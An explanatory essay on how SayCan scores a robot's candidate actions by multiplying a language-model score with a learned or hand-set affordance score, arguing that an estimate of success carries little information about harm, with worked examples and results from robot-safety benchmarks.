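# SayCan's affordance scores: what a robot's estimate of success says about feasibility and about harm

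## How SayCan chooses a robot's next action

SayCan uses a large language model, a program trained to predict text, to direct a robot in response to requests in everyday language. Google's robotics researchers and the company Everyday Robots developed it. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. At each step, SayCan gives every action on the robot's list two scores. The first is an estimate of how well the action fits the request. The second, the affordance score, is an estimate of how likely the robot is to complete the action from its current position. SayCan multiplies the two scores, and the robot carries out the action with the highest product.

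In their abstract, Ahn and colleagues promise actions that are "both feasible and contextually appropriate". An estimate of success bears on whether an action is feasible. It is less clear which number is meant to measure whether the action is contextually appropriate, or whether an action that the robot could easily complete but that would injure someone counts as appropriate.

SayCan addresses the problem that a language model's reply may be useless to a robot. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022), Google's account for general readers, gives an example in which a user reported a spilled drink and asked for help. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, replied "You could try using a vacuum cleaner", and Google's FLAN model apologized for the spill. Neither reply helps a kitchen robot that has no vacuum cleaner and could not use one. Ahn and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack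 of grounding, meaning that nothing ties the model's words to a particular robot in a particular room, and the model receives no information about their effects.

### Skills, policies and the two scores

A skill is a short behaviour the researchers gave the robot, such as "pick up the sponge". Each skill has a text label and a policy, the controller that turns the label and camera images into movements of the arm, gripper and base. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills around 17 objects, though the longer tasks relied mostly on finding or going to things, picking them up and putting them down. No single skill is enough to deal with a spill, so a planner chooses which skill comes next.

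Robot builders still divide the work this way. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a general-purpose model selects and coordinates capabilities that trained policies supply. The division is no longer strict, however. On 42 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, issued the movement commands itself. It had no training for those tasks and succeeded 22.48% of the time, compared with 19.34% for the best trained policy in the comparison. Both rates are low, so it is still worth estimating a skill's chance of success before trying it.

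SayCan uses a language model to score a list of skill labels instead of letting it write free text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it, so the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, taken in order. SayCan gives the model the request and the opening of an answer ("I would: 1."), then computes the probability of each skill label as the continuation. That probability is the label's language score. SayCan can choose only labels on the list, so it cannot select an action such as going to the shop for an apple.

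The language score measures how likely a skill's wording is, but Ahn and colleagues treat it as the probability that the skill is the right next step. They warn that a misspelled label, or "a" in place of "an", can distort the score. They also put 17 worked examples before the request to show the format of the answer. In a text-only simulation, the planner found a correct plan and stopped at the right point for 10% of requests without examples and 88% with all 17.

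SayCan's learned affordance scores come from a different kind of model, called a value function. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward, and a value function estimates the total reward that the policy will collect from the present state. If the reward is 1 when the robot completes the skill and 0 otherwise, the expected reward equals the chance of success, so a policy that succeeds seven times in ten from some position has a value of 0.7 there. With a Red Bull can and an apple in view, the value functions for picking up either one are high; in an empty stretch of floor, every "pick up" skill scores low. Some of SayCan's affordance scores come from hand-set rules instead, and the learned ones need adjusting before they behave like probabilities.

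### The loop on a spilled drink

The user says "I spilled something, can you help?" The planner computes a language score for every skill label and an affordance score for every skill in the present state, and multiplies the two. With invented numbers, part of the first round might look like this:

| Skill label | Language score | Affordance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
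| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

"Pick up the sponge" has the best language score, but there is no sponge within reach, so SayCan chooses "find a sponge". Ahn and colleagues show a similar case on their project page and say the affordances can "override" the language model. SayCan does not choose the apple, which the robot could easily pick up, because doing so would not help with a spill.

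The robot then executes "find a sponge", and the planner appends that label to the text as step 1. The planner scores every skill again using the longer text and a new camera view. The sponge is now in front of the robot, so the affordance score for picking it up has risen, and "pick up the sponge" becomes step 2. Step 3 is "bring it to you". The loop ends when "done", which is also on the list of options, has the highest combined score, as it does here after step 3.

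The planner adds a skill's label to the text whether or not the skill worked. If the sponge slips from the gripper, the text still lists it as picked up, and the failure shows up only in the next round of affordance scores. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this and point to later work that feeds reports of success or failure back to the language model.

### The probability behind the product

Multiplying the two scores follows from a small probabilistic argument. Ahn and colleagues want the probability that a given skill will make progress on the user's instruction, and they write it as

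p(c_i | i, s, ℓ_π) ∝ p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i)

Here i is the instruction, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, π is a skill, and ℓ_π is the skill's text label. The event c_π is the robot completing the skill, and c_i is the skill making progress on the instruction. The first factor on the right is the affordance score ("world-grounding" in the SayCan paper), and the second is the language score ("task-grounding"). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", which is enough because the planner only has to rank skills.

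The formula rests on an assumption. A skill that succeeds makes progress with probability p(ℓ_π | i), the probability that it was the right skill to choose, and a skill that fails makes progress with probability zero. Adding up the two cases gives

p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i) + (1 − p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)) · 0

and the second term vanishes, leaving the product.

This simplification is reasonable for moving a sponge across a kitchen, but it allows only two outcomes, progress and no progress. The formula has no term for making matters worse, so a failed attempt counts as zero whether the gripper closes on air or knocks a glass off the counter. The formula also uses the instruction i only in the language score and the state s only in the affordance score.

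### Affordances "for good or ill"

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance", which for him meant more than a chance of success. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A fire affords warming and burning, a knife affords cutting or being cut depending on how a person handles it, and the edge of a cliff affords walking along and falling off. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, he proposed the term as an alternative to "value" in the philosophers' sense, so it covered both benefit and injury from the start.

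SayCan's affordance scores share two other features with Gibson's concept of an affordance. First, Gibson's affordances are relative to a body. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand, for example, but not a ten-inch one. SayCan's score is likewise relative to one robot and its trained policies. Second, Gibson held that an affordance does not change with the observer's needs, so a postbox affords posting letters even to someone with no letter to post. Similarly, SayCan's affordance score for "pick up the apple" is the same whether the user wants an apple or a sponge, because the instruction is not used to compute it.

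Gibson's affordances include what things offer for ill as well as for good, but SayCan's scores leave out the ill. Ahn and colleagues cite him for a narrower idea, a function that specifies whether a skill is possible in a given state. Being cut is not a skill on the robot's list, so it has no score. The scores also don't cover what things afford anyone else in the room, although Gibson thought children have to learn what things afford other people as well as themselves.

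The narrower sense comes most directly from an earlier Google method. In *Value Function Spaces*, Shah, Xu and colleagues (2021) computed the value function of each of a robot's skills in the present state and used the resulting list of numbers as a complete description of the scene for planning. Two scenes that differ only in the colour of the desk, the pose of the arm or the presence of irrelevant objects should produce the same list. The researchers count this as a strength, and it does help with generalising to new rooms, since their planner transferred to unfamiliar mazes better than the alternatives they tried. But "irrelevant" here means irrelevant to whether the skills succeed, so a person standing near the table is irrelevant if the robot's chance of completing each skill stays the same.

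### Infeasible, unwanted and harmful actions

An action can be a bad choice because it is infeasible, unwanted or damaging. An infeasible action is one that the robot cannot complete from its present state, such as picking up a sponge that is in another room. An unwanted action is one that the robot can complete but the user would not want, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, if the user has spilled a coke and asks for something to clean it up, bringing a fresh can is wrong only because of what the user asked for. When Ahn and colleagues changed the request to "bring me a replacement", SayCan correctly planned to fetch a coke can.

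A harmful action injures people, damages property or wrongs someone, whether or not the robot completes it. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) give a clear kitchen example in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. The instruction is "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both satisfy the instruction, but only the drawer keeps the knife away from the child. They encode the danger as a conditional effect, in which placing the knife on the table raises a danger counter only if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if the counter is still at zero at the end. One of the 17 examples in SayCan's own prompt is a request to put a knife and a banana on the table, which is sensible in an office kitchen full of adults.

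An action can be both infeasible and harmful, as when a robot tries to lift a pan of hot oil that is too heavy for its arm and tips it over. Ahn and colleagues drew similar distinctions when they sorted recordings of the SayCan robot. They asked human raters to mark an episode as unsafe if the robot collided with its environment, undesirable if it disturbed objects unrelated to the skill, and infeasible if it could not perform the skill or had already done so. They used these marks to exclude episodes from the policies' training data, not as a third factor in choosing a skill.

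There is good evidence that the ability to make feasible plans does not ensure that those plans are safe. Zhang and colleagues gave 23 language models written descriptions of tasks with a hidden danger, which each model had to infer from context. On the 1,044 hardest tasks, the best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a workable plan 0.4% of the time and produced a dangerous one about 28% of the time. Among 18 open-source models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided the danger, workable or not, stayed between 38% and 57%. The study tested only written plans, without a robot or an affordance score, and newer models may do better.

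The affordance score covers whether an action is feasible, so whether it is "contextually appropriate" must depend on something else or on both scores together. This is difficult partly because "context" can mean the request or the room. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an apple. The right steps change if no apple is in view or if the robot is already holding one. Those are facts about the room, and the affordance score can reflect them because they change what the robot can do.

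A child beside the table need not affect the robot's ability to put down a knife. If the user mentions the child, those words become part of the text that the language model scores, and "put down the knife" may rank lower as a result. Otherwise, only the camera picks up the child, and the basic version of SayCan doesn't pass camera images to the language model. A learned affordance score might fall if the child's presence also made the skill likely to fail, but Ahn and colleagues fixed the score for putting things down at 1, so the child's presence could not lower it.

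## How the affordance scores are learned and set

For long tasks, Ahn and colleagues took affordance scores from a trained value function only for the "pick up" skills. They set the scores for all other skills, including putting things down, using distances, simple rules and constants. The pick score is therefore the only one that could be learned from recorded successes and failures, and the only one that could respond to harm without a programmer having written that in.

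### Learning from one reward at the end

During a "pick up" skill, the robot takes many small actions. Each one moves the gripper or the base, opens or closes the gripper, or ends the attempt, which is called an episode. The robot receives a reward of 1 or 0 only at the end of the episode, and the learning algorithm has to estimate from that one number how good each earlier action was.

Temporal-difference learning does this by working backwards. It learns a function Q(s, a), the reward to expect if the robot makes movement a in state s and chooses the best movements it knows after that. For every recorded movement, the algorithm computes a target

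y = R(s, a) + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

and adjusts Q(s, a) towards it. R(s, a) is the reward that comes straight after the movement, which is 0 until the episode ends, and s′ is the state the movement led to. The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1 that shrinks rewards lying further in the future. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PI-QT-Opt*, describe this procedure for QT-Opt, the Google algorithm underlying the method that Ahn and colleagues used.

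Suppose, with invented numbers and γ = 1, that the gripper already surrounds a can and the final grip holds nine times in ten. The target is 1 when the grip holds and 0 when it fails, so Q for gripping settles near 0.9. One movement earlier, the gripper is still short of the can. Reaching forward gives no immediate reward, but two times in three it leads to the state with value 0.9. Otherwise it pushes the can out of reach, and the value is 0. Q for reaching forward therefore settles near 0.6. Repeating the calculation for each earlier movement gives an estimated chance of success from the start of the episode.

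In SayCan, a neural network computes Q. It takes in the camera image, the candidate movement, the height of the gripper and a numerical encoding of the skill's label, so one network serves many skills. Its last step is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes any number x into the range from 0 to 1. Ahn and colleagues trained it with a log loss,

−[y · log Q + (1 − y) · log(1 − Q)]

which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the same movement in the same state leads to success seven times in ten, the average loss is smallest at Q = 0.7. With enough representative data and no discounting, then, the output would be a probability of success. The sigmoid alone guarantees only that the number lies in the right range.

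### Rewards and images from a simulator

An episode earns a 1 if it is judged a success. Ahn and colleagues had human raters watch a video of the robot together with the instruction, and counted the episode as a success if two of three raters agreed that it was. *MT-Opt* (2021), whose reinforcement learning method they followed, automates this judgement with a trained success detector that assigns 0 or 1 for each task based on an image of the outcome.

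SayCan's value functions were trained in a simulated copy of the kitchen, where 3,000 processors ran episodes in parallel. Human raters could hardly have scored that many episodes. Lee and colleagues, who trained controllers for SayCan's pick, move and knock skills in simulation, computed the reward from the simulator's exact record of each object's position. SayCan's simulator probably did the same, though this is an inference. Either way, the reward depends on whether the robot completed the skill, and anything else that happened during the episode affects the reward only if it affected completion.

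A network trained only on computer graphics tends to do badly on photographs. Ahn and colleagues therefore passed the simulated images through RetinaGAN, a network that makes them look more realistic while preserving the general structure of the objects. They started training with simulated demonstrations, which supplied the first successes, and continued with episodes the learner collected itself. Training took about 100 hours on 16 of Google's specialised chips. They also tuned the sampling of old episodes so that successes would make up about half of the training data for each skill. This gives the network plenty of examples of both success and failure, but a robot's attempts in a kitchen would not be split so evenly.

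Once trained, the network rates single movements, and the planner needs one number per skill. Ahn and colleagues take the rating of the best available movement:

v(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

It is impossible to check every possible movement, so SayCan uses the cross-entropy method to search for the one with the highest Q. Lee and colleagues explain that the method draws a batch of random movements, keeps those with the highest Q, draws a new batch clustered around them, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The highest Q found, v(s), is the skill's raw value in the current state.

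Taking a maximum makes v(s) drift upwards, because the search tends to land on movements the network overrates rather than those it underrates. QT-Opt counters this during training by computing its targets from the lower of the estimates from two delayed copies of the network. The problem is worst for movements that are rare in the data. Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *Q-Transformer*, trained a later Google model on a fixed set of recordings and had to push the values of all unrecorded movements towards 0. Performance collapsed when they removed that correction.

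SayCan's learner could try an overrated movement in the simulator, fail, and lower its estimate, but this could not correct its estimates for movements that work in the simulator and fail on a real robot.

### An estimate for one controller and movements from another

SayCan moves the robot's arm with a policy that Ahn and colleagues trained by behavioural cloning, a form of imitation in which a network learns to reproduce the movements of human operators. The operators recorded 68,000 demonstrations with virtual-reality controllers over 11 months, and Ahn and colleagues added 12,000 successful episodes filtered from 276,000 that the robots had run on their own. The value functions could also control the arm, by choosing the movement with the highest Q, but SayCan does not use them this way.

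Ahn and colleagues chose this arrangement because the imitation policies succeeded more often, but imitation gives no estimate of success. Results from Lee and colleagues give some idea of the gap in success rates. They trained QT-Opt controllers in simulation for SayCan's skills and ran them on a real robot in the same kitchen setting, where the controllers picked up the requested object 28.7% of the time. In Ahn and colleagues' tests in the mock kitchen, the robot carried out all 15 single-skill requests, five of which were different ways of asking it to pick up a coke can.

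This comparison is rough. Lee and colleagues told their controllers which object to pick by marking its position on an image instead of using a text label, so these were not SayCan's exact models. The test was also small, with five requests for one kind of can. Still, a controller that fails most of the time should not have the same probability of success as one that rarely fails.

The raw value therefore estimates how well the reinforcement-learned controller would do from the present state, within the limits of the simulator, but the imitation policy moves the arm. This mismatch often matters little, because both controllers need the can to be in view and within reach. A value that drops when the can is missing is useful whichever one is in control. The value is a weaker guide to behavior specific to the imitation policy. For example, the score for picking up a bottle need not fall if that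 policy tends to fumble tall bottles, or rise if Ahn and colleagues improve the policy with better demonstrations.

The value function's training also does not reflect how gently the robot moves. Human operators may have taught the imitation policy to steer around a glass or to clip it on the way past, but the value function learned from different episodes with a different controller.

Chebotar and colleagues later removed the mismatch by using one model, Q-Transformer, for both jobs. Its Q-values serve as the affordance scores, and the robot makes the movements with the highest Q-values. The researchers report that this combination outperformed earlier methods at planning and carrying out long tasks.

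### A formula for each family of skills

The raw value needs adjusting before it can serve as a score. Ahn and colleagues write that their value functions "require calibration" because of training artifacts, and that they set the parameters by experiment. The table gives their rule for each family of skills.

| Skill family | What moves the robot | Affordance score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
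| Pick up an object | Imitation policy | clamp((v − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2), 0, 1) | Learned value, hand-set limits |
| Go to a place, find an object | Route planner | Apparently (100 − d)/100, with d the distance in metres | Distance rule |
| Put down an object | Scripted arm motion | 1.0 | Constant |
| Drawer skills | Imitation policy | Possible if the robot is next to the drawer | Proximity rule |
| Terminate ("done") | Nothing | 0.1 | Constant |

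Ahn and colleagues found that the raw value for picking generally had a minimum when the skill was impossible and a maximum when it succeeded. They set these limits at 0.2 and 0.5, rescaled the range between them to run from 0 to 1, and clamped the result, so raw values below 0.2 become 0 and those above 0.5 become 1. A raw value of 0.45 becomes (0.45 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2), or about 0.83.

Stretching the raw value makes sense only because that value is not an accurate probability. If it were, the stretch would turn an even chance of success into certainty. The stretch puts impossible picks at or near 0 and good ones near 1, so the planner can drop a skill that cannot work. But two constants can't make the scores in between match real success rates, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that the robot will succeed 83 times in 100.

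The formula for scoring navigation seems to contain a misprint. The printed fraction has d_max − d_min on both top and bottom, so the score is 1 whatever the distance d. Ahn and colleagues say that the score depends on distance and give limits of 100 metres and 0, so they very likely meant (d_max − d)/(d_max − d_min), which is (100 − d)/100. The difference hardly matters indoors, where a counter five metres away scores 0.95 with the corrected formula and 1 with the printed one.

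Neither version of the score estimates the robot's chance of reaching its destination. Ahn and colleagues assume that the robot knows where every object is, and they leave navigation to a conventional route planner. A person standing in the way doesn't change the score, however the route planner responds.

Ahn and colleagues give two accounts of the affordance score for placing objects. One passage says the score depends on the state of the gripper, presumably on whether it is holding anything. The list of formulas sets the score at 1.0 in all cases, which they justify by saying that the language model already accounts for placing coming after picking. The motion is scripted, with the arm following a planned path until the gripper touches a supporting surface and then opens. They say that a proper affordance function for placing could improve the system.

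The drawer rule is the clearest case of a high score for a skill that often fails. If the robot is next to the drawer, the planner treats every drawer skill as possible. Over 21 requests such as "restock the coke and pepsi into the drawer", the planner chose a correct sequence every time, but the robot carried it out only 33% of the time. It mostly failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully. The 33% is for whole sequences, so a single drawer skill may have succeeded more often, but the rule would have given it the same score either way. Ahn and colleagues left drawer skills out of their main tests because the skills were not consistent enough.

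SayCan gives "done" a set affordance score of 0.1, rather than an estimated one, so that planning stops when no feasible skill is left. This score is also a floor that other skills have to beat.

Ahn and colleagues also cap the score of a completed skill so that the robot doesn't repeat it. Without the cap, the distance formula would score going to the table highest when the robot is already standing there. A value function has the same weakness, because a robot already holding the can is one short step from the reward for picking it up.

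Most of SayCan's affordance scores are thus not learned estimates of success. In the plan for the spilled drink, the scores for "find a sponge" and presumably "bring it to you" come from a distance rule, the score for "done" is a constant, and only the score for "pick up the sponge" comes from a value function. The version of SayCan that Ahn and colleagues released publicly has no value function. It runs on a simulated tabletop, and its affordances depend on whether an object detector finds the named block or bowl.

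The planner can accept any number from 0 to 1, and Ahn and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength. But a reader can't interpret a score of 0.9 without knowing which family the skill belongs to. The flexibility would also let a programmer account for harm by hand, for example with a rule that lowers the score for "put down the knife" when a child is near, though none of the published formulas does this.

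### How accurate the value estimates are

A robot's estimates of success are well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds about 70% of the time when the estimate is 0.7. A poorly calibrated model can still be good at telling possible skills from impossible ones, and the planner depends heavily on this ability.

Chebotar and colleagues tested how well Q-values identify feasible tasks in recordings of real robots. They compared their own model, Q-Transformer, with a QT-Opt model trained in simulation, as SayCan's was. The QT-Opt model had a precision of 0.61, meaning that 39 of every 100 tasks it marked as feasible were not, and a recall of 0.68, meaning that it missed 32 of every 100 feasible tasks. Q-Transformer had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.89, but it had the advantage of training on real recordings. SayCan also had to work from real camera images, so the QT-Opt figures are probably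 the better guide to its value functions.

Without an extra step in training, Q-Transformer had a recall of 0.93 but a precision of 0.58, because it classified nearly every task as feasible. Chebotar and colleagues corrected this by relabelling episodes with a different task, chosen at random, and setting the reward to 0. This teaches the network, for example, that a recording of a robot picking up an apple does not show success at opening a drawer. The method is crude, since the other task may have been possible in that scene, but it raised precision considerably with little loss of recall.

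Ahn and colleagues report errors of this kind in SayCan. They tested 11 instructions that depend on the robot's current state, such as a request to put a coke on the counter when the robot is already holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, and they attribute the failures mostly to misjudged affordances. Across all 101 instructions, they attribute 35% of the planning errors to the affordance scores and the rest to the language model.

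Discounting makes the raw value harder to read as a probability. Chebotar and colleagues write that their Q-values may be interpreted as probabilities of success, but they train with γ = 0.98, and their episodes last 35 steps on average. A robot certain to succeed on step 35 would have a value of about 0.5 at the first step and 1 at the last.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of whether robot policies contain internal signals that predict success, makes the same feature explicit. Every state in a failed episode gets a target of 0, and a state in a successful one gets 0.99 raised to the number of steps remaining. The researchers call the result "value-like" and record the time remaining separately to check whether a predictor has learned anything beyond how many steps are left.

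If SayCan's discount was close to these, it would help explain why a good pick had a raw value of only about 0.5, but this is a guess, since Ahn and colleagues mention only artifacts. Discounting also lowers the value of careful movement. With γ = 0.98, a sure success that takes 50 steps because the arm goes the long way round a glass starts at about 0.37, compared with 0.5 for the direct route. The robot will therefore learn to take the direct route unless that route fails more often.

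Later methods fit the final adjustment to data instead of using hand-chosen limits such as SayCan's 0.2 and 0.5. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the probability of success for vision-language-action models, single networks that turn images and instructions into movements. It scores how closely the robot's behaviour so far resembles successful demonstrations. It then runs the policy a few times, labels each run as a success or a failure, and uses Platt scaling to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the score into a probability. The labelled runs come from the same policy that will move the robot, so the estimate describes the right controller. SayCan's limits were not fitted to runs of the policy that moves its robot.

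Value functions can be very accurate classifiers in favourable conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports precision and recall above 95% for the Q-functions of four skills, with an ensemble of eight networks for each skill. These networks were small and lacked the image-processing layers that SayCan's needed, and the movement models trained alongside them were accurate to within a millimetre. SayCan's setting was much harder, since its value functions relied on one camera's view of a kitchen.

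Large general-purpose models do not yet estimate success well by themselves. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested predictions of success made while a simulated robot was working. One method, GVL, asks a general vision-language model for the estimate. With two open Qwen3-VL models, its mean squared error on the LIBERO benchmark of household tasks averaged 0.51 and 0.60, while always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. Its rankings were also weak, with average rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement.

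The researchers' own model, trained for the purpose, tracked success better. In one failed attempt to put a bowl on a plate, its estimate rose when the robot lifted the bowl, fell when the placement became unstable, and stayed low when the bowl tipped over. The tipping kept the estimate low because it spoiled the task. If the robot had knocked over a cup beside the bowl and then set the bowl down neatly, a good estimate of success could have stayed high.

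### Episodes marked unsafe

Ahn and colleagues collected human judgements about some kinds of damage. Raters marked episodes "unsafe" for collisions, "undesirable" for disturbed objects and "infeasible" for impossible or already finished skills. A single mark kept an episode out of the data for behavioural cloning. If an operator uses the robot to pick up a can and sends a cup rolling across the counter, the raters may agree that the robot picked up the can, but one mark of "undesirable" keeps the imitation policy from learning to copy that reach.

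The exclusion probably makes the robot better behaved, since an imitation policy learns to repeat what it sees and should collide less often if its examples contain no collisions. But the policy learns only how operators tended to move, not that collisions are bad. In an arrangement of objects unlike any in the recordings, it has no examples to copy, and nothing in its training favors a gentle failure over a violent one. The definitions also don't cover every kind of harm, since a robot can put a knife within a child's reach without colliding with or disturbing anything.

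The marks do not affect the affordance score, because Ahn and colleagues applied them to the data for the imitation policies, whereas the value functions learned from simulated episodes with a reward for success. If the cup rolled in simulation, the episode would normally still earn the full reward of 1, provided the can ended up in the gripper. The value function would then count that reach as a success, while the imitation policy would never be trained on the human version.

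Even if the same filter had covered the value function's data, excluding the marked episodes would not have taught the value function to score similar actions lower, because it learns only from the rewards of the episodes it is trained on. It would have had less experience near cups. To lower the score, Ahn and colleagues would have had to keep the marked episodes and give them a reward of 0. The score would then have combined failure with harm, so a pick that fails half the time and one that always works but breaks a cup half the time would both score 0.5.

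The raters' "infeasible" marks would have been directly useful for the affordance score, because they are human judgements of feasibility, which the score is supposed to estimate. The episodes marked infeasible were negative examples from real cameras, whose images the simulator could only imitate.

Lee and colleagues write that the controllers they trained in this way "do not have any safety guarantees". They say they never tested the controllers near people or animals and that using them there could cause injury or death. They suggest including other agents in the training environments and adding separate safety systems.

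## What a probability of success says about consequences

Ahn and colleagues explain the affordance score with a question: if someone asks the robot to do a skill, "will it do it?" SayCan's scores are only rough estimates. Even if better engineering made them exact, so that a score of 0.9 meant nine successes in every ten attempts, they would still carry very little information about harm.

### Every success counts as 1

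A trajectory is one complete way an attempt could go, from the first movement to the last, including whatever happens around the robot. The same skill from the same starting point can produce many trajectories, since the gripper may slip or the can may roll. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no discounting, a skill's value is a sum over all of them:

V(s) = Σ_τ P(τ | s, π) · 1[τ succeeds]

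P(τ | s, π) is the chance that policy π, starting in state s, produces the trajectory τ. The last term is 1 if that trajectory completes the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is therefore the total probability of the successful trajectories.

The robot might lift the can cleanly in one successful trajectory and knock a glass onto the floor before lifting it in another. Both trajectories have a factor of 1 in the sum, so V would stay the same if the first became less likely and the second more likely by the same amount.

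If two skills have the same V, any formula that uses only V, such as rescaling it, clamping it or comparing it with a threshold, gives the same result for both. More training data or a larger network doesn't help either, because those bring the estimate closer to V, which is the same for both skills. A planner might tell the skills apart using other information, such as a camera image, but the distinction would then come entirely from that information.

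The chance of harm depends on the chance of success, v, in this way:

P(harm) = v · P(harm | success) + (1 − v) · P(harm | failure)

The value of v determines the weights but not the two conditional probabilities, so we can't bound the chance of harm from a success estimate alone. A skill with v = 0.9, or any other value, might never cause harm or might cause it every time. Any link between the estimate and harm has to come from facts about robots and kitchens, such as how often a failed attempt breaks something.

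### A hundred attempts at bringing a drink

Suppose a robot has three versions of a skill for bringing someone a drink, and it tries each 100 times. Version A delivers the drink 90 times and never spills. Version B also delivers it 90 times, but spills some on the carpet in 30 of those deliveries. Version C delivers it 60 times and fails to grasp the cup the other 40 times, without spilling anything.

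| Version | Delivered, no spill | Delivered, with a spill | Not delivered, no spill | Score if delivery counts as success | Score if a spill counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the success label only records whether the drink arrived, A and B both score 0.9, and the scores give the planner no basis for preferring A. Counting a spill as a failure lowers B to 0.6, which correctly ranks it below A. But C also scores 0.6, even though its failures do less harm. When C fails, the owner can let the robot try again, but retrying B means more stains.

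No single success rate can show how all three versions differ in both delivery and spilling. Telling B from C requires a second estimate trained on spills, which is the idea behind a harm value function.

*SAFEVLA-BENCH* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy eight times from each of 200 starting arrangements of objects on a simulated tabletop. The policy completed the task in 1,577 of the 1,600 runs. In 202 of those successes it also broke a safety rule, almost always by pushing another object more than 5 mm. For 170 of the 202, the policy succeeded safely in another run from the same starting arrangement.

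The success label is 1 for both the safe and the unsafe run in such a pair, so it doesn't distinguish them, although the recordings contain the information needed to do so. Fan and colleagues then trained the policy to prefer the safe run in each pair. Averaged over three rounds of training, the share of test runs that broke no rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

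The score can therefore reflect only what the label records, and SayCan's label did not include the raters' "unsafe" marks. Anyone who wants the score to reflect spills and breakages has to include them in the label beforehand and decide how large a spill must be to count.

The second decision can be harder than the programming. Fan and colleagues tried adding a rule about twisting forces to detect, for example, a gripper levering at a drawer front. The rule took fewer than 100 new lines of code, and checking 600 recorded runs took 1.3 seconds. They left it out of their results because they could not justify its limit, which they had taken from the arm's joint specifications. Those specifications don't show how much twisting a drawer can withstand.

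### What drops out of the number

A success estimate doesn't measure how severe an accident would be, and neither does a yes-or-no label for harm. If the limit on contact force is 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg load, a contact of 201 newtons and one of 500 both count as a single violation. Fan and colleagues therefore also measure how far each violation goes past its limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. For force, the scale reaches 1 at 400 newtons, so the 201-newton contact scores 0.005 and the 500-newton one scores 1. In their kitchen tests, π0.5 and another policy, PRTS, each broke a rule in 48.8% of runs, but the average severity was 0.195 for π0.5 and 0.241 for PRTS.

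A probability of success reflects side effects only if they interfere with the task. In *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation*, Ak, Aksoy and Sariel (2023) trained a simulated robot to stir a bowl of 40 small balls with a spoon. The reward was the distance the balls moved, counting only balls in the bowl, so each spill reduced the robot's future reward by only about a fortieth. The trained skill stirred well but spilled 4.55 times per test run on average. The bowl had been fixed in place during training. When Ak and colleagues released it, the robot also pushed it about 11 cm across the table.

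Ak and colleagues also tried a single reward for stirring and for avoiding spills, slides and overturned bowls. With the bowl free to move, spills fell from 2.2 per run to 0.15. But the robot hardly stirred, moving the spoon back and forth in a narrow line, and its stirring reward fell by about half. A different weighting might have worked better, but someone still has to choose how to weigh spills against stirring, and the total reward doesn't show that choice.

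Who gets hurt doesn't affect the number either. If the robot's elbow presses into a cabinet or someone's ribs while the gripper picks up a can, the attempt still counts as a success. Raters also judge the video against the user's instruction, so if the user says to throw away the coke and the robot throws away a colleague's half-full can, that counts as a success too. Newer safety tests only partly address this. Fan and colleagues base their force limit on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, but their simulated kitchens have no people in them, so the limit applies to furniture and objects.

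A success estimate doesn't distinguish damage that can be undone from damage that can't. A salt shaker that the robot has pushed along the counter can be put back, but a broken glass can't be restored. SayCan chooses each step afresh, so it has some chance to recover from the first kind of mistake. The length of a violation isn't a good guide to whether the damage can be undone, because a brief knock is more likely to crack something than a push that leaves an object out of place for longer. Fan and colleagues found that excessive force typically lasted between one and four control steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds, while an object that the robot had pushed aside typically stayed out of place for more than 40 steps.

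The robot receives its reward when the episode ends, so nothing that happens afterwards affects it. A mug left overhanging the edge of a counter counts as a successful placement, even if it falls a minute later. *SafeStage* (2026) tests robot policies on hazards before, during and after a task. The robots completed about a third of all runs, and 70.84% of those successful runs broke the task's safety requirement. Adding a general safety reminder to the instruction lowered that share only to 69.98%.

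For hazards in the final state, the rate with the reminder was 82.17%, which the researchers attribute to placements that leave objects in unsafe or unstable positions. Each task in *SafeStage* has its own safety requirement, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of chores, but they show how often a robot can meet the goal and leave a hazard behind.

### Damage from failed attempts

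The affordance score arguably prevents some harm anyway, because robots do damage when they fail. A robot that reaches for a can beyond its range may push over the things in front of it, and one that lifts a glass with a poor grip may drop it. Ak and colleagues give the example of a robot that slides the pan off the stove while stirring soup, endangering the kitchen and people nearby. If a low affordance score keeps the robot from trying, it also prevents the accident.

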